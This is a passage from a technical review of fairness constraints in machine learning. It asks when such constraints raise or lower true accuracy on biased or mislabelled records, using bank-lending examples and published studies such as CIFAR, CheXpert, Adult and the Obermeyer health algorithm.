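More records shrink v towards zero but leave c and d unchanged, so in a large sample a fairness penalty can improve accuracy only by correcting the distortion in the records. With unlimited records, forcing the two estimates to be equal leaves an error of |d|, while using no penalty leaves an error of |c|. Forcing equality therefore improves accuracy exactly when the true difference between the groups is smaller than the distortion in the records.

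Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data, so v is zero and the whole gain in their model comes from correction. The same is true of Liao and Naghizadeh's lending example, even though they describe fairness constraints as having a regularising effect. Their credit score data give a repayment probability for each score, which they note leaves no randomness when they add bias. A constraint therefore has no variance to reduce.

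In that example, a default costs the firm ten times what it earns from a repaid loan, so it should lend only to people with at least a 10/11 chance of repaying, or about 91%. If the data understate Black applicants' chances by a tenth, even someone certain to repay appears to have a 90% chance, and an unconstrained firm lends to no Black applicants. Every fairness constraint in the experiment prevented this exclusion. When the bias was severe, the firm could earn more under a constraint of equal false positive rates than under no constraint, but the resulting lending rule did not equalise those rates on the correct data.

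Liao and Naghizadeh offer the regularisation explanation for results on two other datasets, Adult and a set of German credit records. They changed some of the training labels, trained logistic regression with and without constraints, and tested against the original labels, which they treated as correct. Some constrained models were more accurate than the unconstrained one. They suggest that the constraints kept the classifier from overfitting the biased training set. This is a broader use of the term than usual, because overfitting normally means fitting chance patterns that would average out in a larger sample, and systematic mislabelling does not average out. Adult also has tens of thousands of records, which is plenty for logistic regression, so most of the gain there probably comes from correcting for the biased labels. Rerunning the experiment with different sample sizes and the same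 share of changed labels would test this.

*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) reports a result that counts against the idea that fairness penalties improve accuracy by reducing variance. It divides the COMPAS defendants by age, gender and ethnicity, which leaves some very small subgroups, where a variance-reducing penalty might be expected to help most. Raising the penalty weight λ from 25 to 60 made predictions more even across ages but less accurate on validation data, and duplicating records from rare subgroups reduced accuracy further. Because the validation labels are the recorded ones, this test cannot show whether the penalty corrects for errors in those labels.

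### A constraint as a belief about the groups

Ridge regression also has a Bayesian reading, in which the penalty represents a belief, held before seeing the records, that the slope is probably close to zero. The bank's penalty likewise represents a prior belief that the two groups repay at similar rates. With λ = 1, it has the same effect as doubling the size of group B's file by adding invented records with group A's repayment rate.

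An ordinary prior belief has the same weight as a fixed number of records, so enough real records will outweigh it. This is sensible when the records are sound, but a large set of corrupted records is no more trustworthy than a small one, and the bank should not defer to its data just because it has a lot of it. A hard constraint is a belief that no number of records can overturn, so it makes sense only if the bank has better grounds for the belief than for trusting its data.

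A constraint therefore helps to the extent that the belief behind it is right and the data would not have supplied it. Blum and Stangl's theorem is an example. Equal opportunity encodes the belief that the best rule approves the same share of would-be repayers in both groups, which is true under their assumptions. With unlimited uncorrupted records, ERM would find the best rule without the constraint. If the belief is false, the constraint excludes the best rule.

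Meeting a fairness constraint is only weak evidence that a model is accurate. Berk and colleagues observe that a perfect predictor would score well on all their unfairness penalties. However, a model that gives everyone the same prediction scores perfectly on them too. The belief that an accurate model would meet the constraint therefore narrows the choice of models, but data are still needed to choose among those that remain.

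The bank also needs evidence for the belief from outside the suspect records. Blum and Stangl relate their model to a distinction by Friedler and colleagues between the qualities a decision is meant to depend on and the observed data. Equal repayment is a claim about the underlying qualities. Evidence for it might come from a separate survey or a lender with better records. Without such evidence, the argument from accuracy could be circular.

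Partial penalties can also improve accuracy by luck. If group A's rate in the example had been 55%, the belief in equality would have been wrong by five points. Yet the error with 2,500 corrupted records would have been only 2.5 points, lower than when the belief was right, because the pull towards group A's higher rate would have offset more of the loan officers' mistake. An improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the groups are equal.

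### Noisy labels and rare classes

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on image classifiers in *Fairness Improves Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data*. They trained networks on data with many wrong labels and a long tail of rare classes. They added a penalty on the difference between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, both measured against these same labels. The groups were sets of similar images. In one version, a pretrained network divided the images into a large group and a small one. In the other, a clustering method created as many groups as there were classes.

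CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. In the most uneven version of CIFAR-10, the most common class had 5,000 training images and the rarest had 50. The CIFAR test sets had correct labels and the same number of images from each class. The table compares ordinary training with and without the penalty. Its three CIFAR rows use the most uneven data and two groups.

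| Training data | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% artificial label errors | 60.0% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% human label errors | 57.4% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% human label errors | 29.0% | 32.0% |
| Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs | 72.7% | 73.0% |

With two groups, the penalty improved accuracy significantly (at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1) in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered six training methods on two datasets with artificial errors. With many groups, only 4 of 12 were significant. Wei and colleagues explain that the estimate of the penalty is very noisy on CIFAR-100 because a training batch of 128 images contains little more than one image per group. A fairness penalty can evidently add variance as well as reduce it.

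Some of the largest gains need careful interpretation. On one version of CIFAR-100, the penalty raised accuracy from 4.8% to 19.1%, but another training method reached 19.4% without it, so ordinary training had failed on that version. In a few settings the penalty reduced accuracy by several points. The CIFAR results are also each network's best test accuracy during training, which overstates accuracy both with and without the penalty. For Clothing1M, accuracy at the end of training is also reported, and the gain is similarly small, from 72.2% to 72.6%.

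Wei and colleagues attribute the gains to the constraint correcting for wrong labels. In a simplified model with two classes, they show that error measured against the corrupted labels equals true error plus terms that depend on differences in error rates between the classes. A constraint that sets those differences to zero removes the extra terms, so among the classifiers that satisfy it, the one with the lowest measured error also has the lowest true error. This classifier is the best overall only if the best overall classifier satisfies the constraint, which Blum and Stangl had to prove.

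However, the artificial errors in the experiments are milder than the bank's. Even with half of the labels wrong, the correct label remained the most common for images of every class, because the errors were spread over several other labels. With unlimited images and a flexible enough network, ERM would overcome such errors without the penalty, at least for images that clearly belong to one class. Some of the gain may therefore come from reducing variance for classes with only 50 images, or 5 in CIFAR-100. Some may also come from subpopulation shift, since the classes differ in size in the training set but are equal in size in the test set. The experiments show that the penalty often helps when all these problems occur together, but they support Blum and Stangl's mechanism only indirectly.

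### Networks that memorise their records

As with group DRO, memorisation can remove the constraint's influence. If a large network makes no training errors, a penalty on error rates has no effect, but the network can still treat the groups differently on new data.

*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) tested several penalties on CheXpert, a set of more than 220,000 chest X-rays, and measured AUC, the chance that a network ranks a randomly chosen image with a disease above one without it. Each cell gives the average AUC over five diseases, first for men and then for women.

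| | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.950, 0.953 | 0.753, 0.753 | 0.816, 0.781 |
| Equalized odds penalty | 0.954, 0.956 | 0.739, 0.742 | 0.786, 0.761 |
| Equal loss penalty | 0.907, 0.907 | 0.769, 0.770 | 0.847, 0.843 |

The network performed almost equally well for men and women on its training images even without a penalty. Adding the equalized odds penalty made it less accurate on new images and widened the average gap between men and women on the test set. A penalty on unequal approval rates also widened the gap.

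By contrast, the equal loss penalty, which requires the average prediction loss to be similar for men and women, worsened the fit to the training images but improved AUC on both validation and test images. We would expect the same pattern from ridge regression, and it is the clearest sign of variance reduction among these experiments. The test set has only 234 images, but the gain also appears in the much larger validation set. However, the penalty also made the network's performance less even across age groups for one disease.

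Cherepanova and colleagues tried applying three penalties to held-out images instead, and each time the average gap between men and women on the test set grew. They suspect that the network overfitted the held-out images as well. Cotter and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem because it uses held-out data only to choose the strength of each constraint, so far fewer numbers are fitted to that data.

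Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, tested the role of memorisation by varying the size of networks trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA's photographs. Such networks miss blond men far more often than blond women. In a small network that could not memorise the data, a fairness penalty cut the difference in miss rates from 48.8 to 37.1 percentage points. In the largest network, which could memorise it, the penalty cut the difference only from 42.5 to 41.6 points. Overall error rose in both networks.

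This is a serious limitation for the recovery argument. If the bank's credit files contained enough detail for a network to memorise every corrupted record, the network would approve all 100 recorded repayers in group A and all 25 in group B, a true positive rate of 100% in both. Equal opportunity would already be satisfied, although the network would still refuse half of group B's real repayers. This problem does not arise in Blum and Stangl's theorem, because their learner has unlimited data and cannot predict each person's label from the features. Demographic parity could still have an effect, as Veldanda and colleagues note, because it compares approval rates rather than errors. The memorising network would approve half of group A but only a quarter of group B.

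Ordinary regularisation can stop a network from memorising its training data, which leaves training errors for the fairness penalty to act on. Veldanda and colleagues compared networks after adjusting their decision thresholds so that miss rates for blond men and women differed by at most ten percentage points. The largest network's error was 5.8% with no penalty and 6.1% with the fairness penalty alone. Combining the penalty with early stopping, which ends training before the network fits every label, reduced the error to 4.7%. Combining it with flooding, which keeps the training loss from reaching zero, also gave 4.7%. Their comparison did not include early stopping or flooding without the penalty, so the fairness penalty may have contributed little to the improvement.

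## The case for repairing the objective instead

A fairness constraint deals with bad records only indirectly, by ruling out some of the wrong classifiers while the learner still minimises error measured on those records. A bank that knows what is wrong with its records could instead correct its objective to account for the faults, train without a constraint, and then check whether adding one improves accuracy. If the correction is complete and records are plentiful, the subset argument shows that it won't. On this view, a constraint that raises accuracy is a sign that the bank hasn't fully corrected its objective.

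### Reweighting the records

In the example with 720 people, two thirds of group B's positives are missing. Blum and Stangl consider giving each remaining positive a weight of 1/β_POS, here 3, so that it also counts for two missing ones.

| Group B | Recorded positives | Recorded negatives | Positives after weighting | True positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive region | 20 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
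| Negative region | 10 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The weighted counts match the true counts, so every classifier's weighted error matches its true error and ERM finds h*. Reweighting works whatever the size of group B, whereas equal opportunity leaves the measured errors wrong and, in this example, works only while group B is less than three quarters of the population. Reweighting also doesn't need equal base rates, provided the bank can learn the weight from another source, such as a survey of borrowers who left.

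Without such a source, the bank can estimate the weight by comparing the groups. Group A has 270 recorded positives and 270 negatives, while group B has 30 and 90, so a weight of 3 makes the ratios match. This estimate assumes that the groups have equal base rates and that missing positives are the only problem.

The same comparison works for the bank whose officers mislabelled half of group B's repayers. Its records list 25 repayers and 75 defaulters in group B, compared with 100 of each in group A, so the weight is again 3. Group B's strong files then have a weighted 60 repayers and 30 defaulters, and its weak files have 15 and 45. ERM therefore learns the correct rule, which is to approve the strong files and refuse the weak ones. The weighted records still give the wrong probabilities, 67% and 25% instead of 80% and 20%, but the errors are too small to change a decision. Blum and Stangl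 prove that in their model this method finds h* at any rate of mislabelling below 100%.

### Finding the weights with a fairness criterion

Jiang and Nachum let the learner find the weight as it trains. They suppose that the true label probabilities satisfy some fairness criterion, such as demographic parity, and that a biased labeller then distorts them. The labeller wants to be accurate, so the recorded probabilities stay as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. (They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) It follows that

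recorded probability of label y ∝ true probability × exp(−Σ λ_k c_k(x, y)),

where each c_k expresses one fairness criterion and λ_k measures how strongly the labels violate it. For demographic parity, this means that the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. Weighting that group's positives can undo it.

Although Jiang and Nachum write about label bias, this model fits missing records better than randomly flipped labels. In the example with 720 people, the missing records reduce the odds by a factor of three in both of group B's regions, from 2:1 to 2:3 in the positive region and from 1:2 to 1:6 in the negative region. The bank's mislabelling cuts the odds by a factor of 6 for strong files but only 2.25 for weak files, so no single weight on positives can restore both.

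A weight can still produce the right decisions. Suppose we apply their algorithm to the bank's records, with demographic parity as the criterion. The first classifier, trained on unweighted records, approves half of group A and nobody in group B. The algorithm then raises the weight of group B's recorded repayers relative to its recorded defaulters, retrains, and checks the approval rates again. Once each repayer counts for more than one and a half defaulters, the 20 repayers among group B's strong files outweigh the 30 defaulters. The classifier now approves half of group B as well, and the weights stop changing.

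Jiang and Nachum prove that with the right values of λ, training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of people. For a sufficiently flexible classifier, they also bound the distance between its predictions and the true label probabilities. The bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(4+2D)), where n is the number of records and D the number of features. With ten features, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as many records, so the theorem shows that the method works given enough records but offers little assurance about any real dataset.

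They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after changing a random 20% of the training labels to "2". They gave each corrective method a target of predicting "2" for 10% of images, the share of 2s in the correct labels.

| Training labels and method | Accuracy on correctly labelled test images |
|---|---|
| Altered labels, no correction | 88.18% |
| Altered labels, predictions adjusted after training | 89.79% |
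| Altered labels, constraint during training | 94.05% |
| Altered labels, reweighting | 96.16% |
| Correct labels | 97.85% |

The constraint closed about 61% of the accuracy gap between training on altered labels and training on correct ones, and reweighting closed about 83%. These results support both sides of the debate, since the constraint raised true accuracy by almost six points and reweighting did better with the same information. The corruption was mild, however. Four fifths of the images of every digit kept the right label, whereas the bank's officers made defaulters the majority among group B's strong files.

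Jiang and Nachum also compared the methods on five standard fairness datasets, using four criteria for each. Reweighting made fewer errors than the constraint in 17 of the 20 comparisons, but more than ordinary training in all 20. On a dataset about crime rates in American communities, reweighting for demographic parity had an error rate of 30.1%, compared with 11.6% for ordinary training. These tests measured error against the recorded labels, so they cannot show how much of the increase was a real loss of accuracy and how much came from correcting biased labels.

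The algorithm adjusts the weights until the classifier meets the chosen fairness criterion, so it still relies on the assumption that the true labels meet that criterion too. If they don't, reweighting will push the learner toward the wrong classifier, just as a constraint would.

### Correcting the group proportions

Asiaee and Aryan apply the case for repair to subpopulation shift, where only the groups' proportions are wrong. They break down the difference in true error between a constrained classifier and ERM:

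constrained error − ERM's error = estimation error + price of fairness − ERM's excess error.

Estimation error is the gap between the constrained classifier and the best one that meets the constraint. ERM's excess error is the gap between ERM and the best classifier overall. The first two terms on the right are never negative, so the constrained classifier can beat ERM only when ERM's excess error is large. Training on the wrong proportions can cause this. Asiaee and Aryan therefore recommend correcting the proportions first, then comparing the constrained classifier with the resulting classifier.

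The obvious correction gives each group its true share of the weight. If a minority supplies 10% of the records but makes up 30% of the population, its records would get 30% of the weight. With limited data this can be too much, because the result then depends heavily on which few minority records happen to be in the sample. Let w be the minority's weight, t its true share, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of minority and majority records. For regularised models with a smooth loss, Asiaee and Aryan prove that the expected excess loss is at most

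a(w − t)² + c[w²/n₁ + (1 − w)²/n₀].

The first term is the cost of using the wrong proportions. The constant a depends on how differently the two groups pull the model, and it is zero if the same model suits both. The second term is variance. It is lowest when w equals the minority's share of the records, s, which is the weight ERM uses. The w that minimises the whole bound lies between the two shares:

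w* = (1 − γ)t + γs, where γ = b/(a + b) and b = c(1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

This is shrinkage, which adds some bias to reduce variance, as in ridge regression. In the example with shares of 10% and 30%, if a is a tenth of c, the best weight for the minority is about 19% with 100 records, 28% with 1,000 and 29.8% with 10,000. Since a and c are usually unknown, Asiaee and Aryan choose γ by cross-validation, comparing several values on held-out records.

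In a simulation with 2,000 records, the minority made up 10% of the training data and 50% of the population. Loss was lowest, at 0.542, with a weight of 30%, compared with 0.551 for ERM, which leaves the proportions alone, and 0.556 for full correction. These differences are much smaller than the spread between runs, about 0.04, but full correction did no better on average than ERM.

Their main demonstration uses Adult, a census dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000. Women made up 5% of the 1,000 training records but half of the test population. Adding a demographic parity penalty raised accuracy from ERM's 74.8% to 76.2%. Correcting the baseline with shrinkage alone raised it to 77.5%, 1.3 points above the parity model. Asiaee and Aryan conclude that the penalty helped only by compensating for the wrong proportions in the training data.

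These numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. All the results below are for test populations that are half women.

| Women's share of the Adult training data | ERM | Shrinkage | Parity penalty without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.9% | 83.1% | 78.8% |
| 5% (1,000 records) | 74.8% | 77.5% | 76.2% |
| 1% (1,000 records) | 82.3% | 82.4% | not tested |

With the same number of records and a more severe shift, ERM scored 82.3%, compared with 74.8% in the demonstration. At a 10% share it scored 82.8%. We would therefore expect a score between 82% and 83% at a 5% share, and nothing in the description of the experiment accounts for the lower figure. If ERM had scored 82%, the parity model would have been about six points worse before any correction, and there would have been no gain to explain.

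The figures look even stranger given the base rates in Adult. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000, so in a population that is half women, predicting that nobody earns that much would be right about 79% of the time. All three models in the demonstration scored below that. The demonstration also has no measure of spread, although the other comparisons on Adult average 20 runs.

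The correction makes little difference elsewhere on Adult. With women at 1% of the training records, shrinkage changed ERM's accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.2 points, depending on the sample size. Full correction did worse than ERM at every size. With 1,000 records, full correction puts half the total weight on ten women, each counting 99 times as much as a man. Apart from the demonstration, the largest gain from shrinkage came on COMPAS, where accuracy rose from 65.2% to 66.8% when Black defendants were 10% of the training data and half the population.

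Asiaee and Aryan also give a formula for when a constraint will appear to beat ERM. It treats the constraint as if it gave the minority some effective weight w_f, and predicts an apparent gain when

|w_f − t| < |s − t| − √(price of fairness / a).

The derivation compares an upper bound on the constrained classifier's error with an upper bound on ERM's, and leaves out variance. The classifier with the lower bound can still have the higher error, so we can't use the formula to predict which will be more accurate. A constraint also isn't always equivalent to reweighting the groups. The comparison of equal error rates with worst-group training showed that a constraint can lead to a classifier that wouldn't be optimal for any set of group shares.

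The breakdown into three terms is an identity, so it doesn't depend on the formula or the demonstration. It is still a good reason to compare constraints with corrected baselines. For example, Maity and colleagues measured their accuracy gains on balanced populations against models trained on the original proportions, and a reweighted model might have matched those gains.

But Asiaee and Aryan assume that each group's own records are sound, and they recognise that the recommendation therefore does not extend to Blum and Stangl's setting. Correcting the proportions would not help the bank with mislabelled repayers. Doubling the weight of every record in group B turns 20 repayers against 30 defaulters into 40 against 60, so ERM still refuses everyone in the group.

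### When the records hide the weight

Blum and Stangl respond to reweighting by arguing that the right correction depends on the exact form of the bias. They construct a case with two biases whose effects on the base rate cancel out. The best classifier is perfect (η = 0), a quarter of each group is positive (p = 1/4), and two thirds of group B's negatives are missing from the records (β_NEG = 1/3). None of group B's positives are missing, but the labellers marked half of them as negative (ν = 1/2).

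If group B has 240 people, the counts are:

| Group B | True positives | True negatives | Recorded positives | Recorded negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive region | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Negative region | 0 | 180 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 180 | 30 | 90 |

A quarter of group B's records are positive, just as in group A, so matching base rates gives every record a weight of 1. On these records, h* and the classifier that refuses everyone in group B both make 30 errors, so they tie under ERM. If the labellers had mislabelled 40 of the 60 positives instead of 30, matching base rates would give each remaining positive in group B a weight of 5/3. The positive region would then have about 33 weighted positives against 40 negatives, and ERM would select the classifier that refuses everyone in group B.

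Equal opportunity recovers h* in the original case however large group B is, because a classifier that refused everyone in group B would also have to refuse every positive in group A, where the labels are right. With 40 positives mislabelled, equal opportunity still recovers h* as long as group B is less than three quarters of the population.

The failure lies in how the bank chose the weight, since a suitable weight always exists in this model. A weight on group B's recorded positives of

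(ν + β_NEG/β_POS) / (1 − ν)

makes recorded positives and negatives balance exactly where the true probability is 1/2, which puts the cut-off in the right place. In the original case the weight is 5/3. The bank can't calculate it from the records alone, because different combinations of missing and mislabelled examples can leave the same counts.

Combining the two remedies avoids this problem. Following Jiang and Nachum's idea, the bank can leave group A's records alone and adjust the weight on group B's recorded positives until the two groups' true positive rates match. In the case with 40 mislabelled positives, group B's classifier refuses everyone until the weight passes 2. It then switches to h*, and both groups have a true positive rate of 100%.

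The combination also works when group B is too large for the constraint alone. In the earlier example, where two thirds of the positives were missing and group B made up four fifths of the population, ERM with equal opportunity refused everyone and was right 50% of the time. Any weight between 1.5 and 6 gives h* and an accuracy of 66.7%, and only weights in that range equalise the true positive rates. The constraint allows group B's bad records to change decisions about group A, whereas the adjusted weight affects only group B. This advantage depends on having a separate rule for each group, because with one shared rule, changing group B's weights would also affect group A.

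Both the repair and the constraint therefore require knowledge that the corrupted records can't supply:

| Remedy | What the bank has to know |
|---|---|
| Weights from known loss rates | what share of each label is missing, and that no labels are wrong |
| Weights from matching base rates | that the true base rates are equal, and that only one kind of bias is present |
| Jiang and Nachum's weights | which fairness criterion the true labels meet, and roughly how the bias acts |
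| Asiaee and Aryan's weights | each group's share of the true population, and that its own records are sound |
| Equal opportunity constraint | that the best rule has equal true positive rates, that group B's recorded positives are a random sample of its true ones, and that group A's records are sound and numerous enough |

A bank with a good estimate of the loss or mislabelling rate should use that estimate to correct the objective, because the correction doesn't require any assumption about equality between the groups. If the bank knows only that the best rule treats would-be repayers equally, it can't calculate the weights directly and has to use the fairness criterion in some form, though not necessarily as a constraint.

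### Keeping fairness out of the predictor

Some economists go further and object to fairness constraints on training even when the aim is fairness itself. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a preference for fairness should change only how people use a prediction, for example by setting a different threshold for each group, and not how they estimate it.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, prove a version of this. They imagine a social planner who must fill a limited number of places and values good outcomes more when they go to a disadvantaged group. The planner's best policy is to predict each applicant's outcome as accurately as possible and admit everyone above a threshold set for their group. If outcomes in group B count for 25% more, and group A's threshold is a predicted outcome of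 50, then group B's is 40. A stronger preference for group B lowers its threshold further but doesn't change any prediction. A constraint on training could only discard information the planner might use.

The result also covers biased data, because the planner distinguishes the measured outcome from the outcome that matters. She ignores the data only if she believes the measured outcome carries no information about the one that matters. Otherwise, given enough records, she can predict the measured outcome accurately and then use her beliefs about how the two are related to convert those predictions into predictions of the outcome that matters.

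In the bank example, an accurate model of the mislabelled records gives group B's strong files a 40% chance of recorded repayment and its weak files 10%. If the planner believes that the officers mislabelled half of the repayers, she doubles both figures and gets the true 80% and 20%. Her belief needn't be precise, since any estimate of the mislabelling rate between 20% and 80% puts strong files above 50% and weak files below it. But the belief has to come from outside the records, because they would look the same if the officers had made no mistakes and group B really did repay less often.

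The two camps disagree less than they seem to. The economists object to constraints that express a preference, whereas Blum and Stangl use a constraint to express a belief about the data. A planner who believed that the groups' true positive rates were equal would use that belief when converting her predictions, and could reach the same classifier. Her method is more flexible, because she can hold the belief with any degree of confidence, but she has to specify how the measured and true outcomes are related in more detail than equal opportunity requires.

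*An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, a companion paper by the same economists (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), splits the gap between groups in average predictions into three parts: differences in base rates, measurement error and estimation error. Better data or a better algorithm can reduce only the last two. In the bank's records, the whole 25-point gap in recorded repayment is measurement error, so removing it brings the predictions closer to the truth. If the base rates really differed, removing the whole gap would introduce new errors.

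Bias in past decisions can also make the group it harms look better in the data. Rambachan and colleagues describe judges who require Black defendants to pose less risk than white defendants to be released before trial. Records of who later fails to appear in court cover only released defendants, so Black defendants look safer in those records. An algorithm trained on them would favour Black defendants, partly reversing the judges' bias. Someone who assumed that the records overstated Black defendants' risk, and reweighted them to compensate, would be correcting in the wrong direction.

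Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, restates the case for unconstrained prediction with group thresholds and puts its accuracy advantage over constrained algorithms at 5% to 30%. The paper cites no studies for that range. Its argument that a constraint can at best match the unconstrained approach assumes that the algorithm predicts the right outcome, or that someone can convert its predictions into predictions of that outcome.

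### When the predicted outcome is the wrong one

Rambachan and colleagues state that their result assumes agreement on which outcome matters, and they accept that choosing the outcome is a separate problem. As an example of what can go wrong without that agreement, they cite an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

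The programme was meant for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted their future health care costs. Sicker patients usually cost more, so cost looked like a reasonable proxy. However, Black patients had less access to care, and health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. At the 97th percentile score, which triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

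Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved this problem, and neither would changing the thresholds alone, because the scores ranked patients by the wrong quantity. The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they changed the target to a combination of predicted cost and predicted health. This reduced the bias by 84% according to HealthExec, or 86% according to Chicago Booth.

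This is the best real example of repairing the objective, and it worked because the hospital had diagnoses and laboratory results that measured illness more directly. A fairness constraint on the cost data would have been a poor substitute. Equal opportunity, for instance, would have equalised selection rates among patients with high recorded costs. That would have corrected the bias only if the sick Black patients with high costs were a random sample of all sick Black patients, but they probably had better access to care than the others.

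Rambachan and colleagues also offer a less charitable reading, in which hospitals and insurers wanted to save money, so cost was the right outcome to predict for them but the wrong one for society. The cost data would then contain no error from the insurers' point of view. Reweighting and equal opportunity help a learner reach its own goal despite bad records, so neither would give such an insurer a reason to select sicker patients.

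## When the constraint lowers true accuracy

The recovery theorem needs the best classifier to satisfy the constraint on the true distribution, and it needs the corrupted records to measure that constraint correctly. Either condition can fail without the other. If the groups really differ, the constraint can exclude the best classifier even when every record is right. If the wrong kind of error gets into the labels, the constraint can exclude the best classifier even when the groups are identical. (A constraint can also do harm when a shift in group proportions is too small to justify it, as in the threshold for risk parity.)

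### Groups that really differ

Suppose a bank has correct records on 200 applicants, 100 from each group, whose credit files come in four grades:

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 people | 20 people |
| 60% | 20 people | 20 people |
| 40% | 20 people | 20 people |
| 10% | 20 people | 40 people |

The base rates of repayment are 58% in group A and 42% in group B. The Bayes optimal classifier approves the top two grades in both groups and makes 44 errors on average. It approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which violates demographic parity. It also approves 83% of group A's repayers but only 71% of group B's, which violates equal opportunity.

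To satisfy either criterion, the bank has to change some decisions from the better option to the worse one. If an applicant repays with probability q, approving them is an error with probability 1 − q and refusing them is an error with probability q. Each change therefore adds |2q − 1| expected errors, which is 0.2 for an applicant with a 60% or 40% chance of repaying and 0.8 for one with a 90% or 10% chance. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, prove for demographic parity that as the bank relaxes the constraint, expected errors fall by |2q − 1| for each decision that changes back.

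The bank loses the least accuracy if it complies by changing its decisions on the people whose chance of repaying is closest to 50%, which means giving each group its own cut-off. For demographic parity, the cut-offs are 60% for group A and 40% for group B. For equal opportunity, they are 60% for group A and about 41% for group B, so nobody in group B gains a loan and the bank equalises the rates by refusing about 11 of the 20 people in group A who have a 60% chance of repaying.

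| Constraint | Approved in A | Approved in B | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 44.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 49 | 40 | 46.2 |
| Equalized odds | 54 | 46 | 46.3 |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 48.0 |

(Under demographic parity, any equal number from 40 to 60 gives the same total.) More data cannot remove these losses, because the bank already knows every probability exactly.

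The constraint can still help when the groups really differ, if the records are also bad. Suppose loan officers mislabel half of group B's repayers in this population. Applicants at every grade in group B then look more likely to default than repay, so unconstrained ERM refuses the whole group and makes 64 errors. ERM with equal opportunity makes about 49, which is more than the best classifier (44) or the best fair one (46) but far fewer than unconstrained ERM.

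### What sets the size of the cost

The example assumes that the bank may use group membership. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, also cover classifiers that see only other features. Let q(x) be the chance that someone with features x repays, and g(x) the chance that they belong to the group with the higher approval rate. For demographic parity, the best classifier approves when

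q(x) > 1/2 + λ(g(x) − k),

where k is a constant and λ sets the strength of the constraint. The cut-off now varies from person to person, and it is higher for people whose features suggest that they belong to the favoured group. When the features reveal group membership, g(x) is always 0 or 1 and the formula reduces to one cut-off per group. Equal opportunity gives a similar rule, in which g(x) is the chance of belonging to the favoured group among people who repay.

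The loss of accuracy depends on how q and g vary together, which Menon and Williamson call the alignment of the two probabilities. If the features that predict repayment carry little information about group membership, the best classifier already treats the groups almost equally and the constraint changes few decisions. If the same features predict both, the constraint changes many decisions, including some that were nearly certain. Menon and Williamson also prove that the loss curve is convex when the fairness measure is a gap in rates, so each further step towards equality reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before it.

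In their simplest illustration, applicants are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1. Those above 0 have a positive label, and those above some point t belong to one of the two groups. The labels are perfectly predictable, so exact demographic parity lowers accuracy by the gap in base rates multiplied by the smaller group's share of the population. When t = 0, group and label coincide, the gap is 100 points and parity lowers accuracy by 50 points. At t = 0.5, the base rates are 100% and 33%, the smaller group is a quarter of the population, and accuracy falls by 16.7 points. At t = 0.8, it falls by 5.6 points, partly because the smaller group is only a tenth of the population and contributes few errors to the total. Equal opportunity doesn't lower accuracy at any t, since a perfect classifier approves everyone with a positive label.

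### Equal base rates are not enough

Groups can have the same base rate and still differ in how predictable they are. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) gives a case in which a bank has perfect evidence about one group and noisy evidence about the other, and its decision rule doesn't see group membership. All the labels are correct, and the noise is only in the evidence the bank has when it decides.

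For example, suppose half of each group repay, and the bank's signal of who will repay is always right for group A and right 60% of the time for group B. If the groups are the same size, following the signal gives an error of 20%, but the bank approves 100% of group A's repayers and only 60% of group B's. Because the signal is more accurate for group A, a single rule for both groups can equalise those rates only by approving people at the same rate whatever their signal, which raises the error to 50%.

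A bank that can use group membership loses less accuracy. Under equalized odds, it can add artificial noise to its decisions about group A until they are as inaccurate as those about group B, which gives an error of 40%. Under equal opportunity, its error is lowest, at 25%, when it approves everyone in group B and keeps following the signal in group A. All of these losses occur with sound data and equal base rates.

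*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves a related bound for criteria that equalise a loss across groups. If error rates must be equal, the overall error is at least the lowest error achievable for the harder group, as in the earlier comparison with group DRO. The theorem also covers partial equality, but its bound is loose there. Suppose group B's error cannot go below 25% and group A's may be as low as half of group B's. The theorem then gives a minimum overall error of 12.5%, whereas averaging the two groups' minimum errors gives 18.75% if the groups are the same size.

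### Estimating the best possible trade-off

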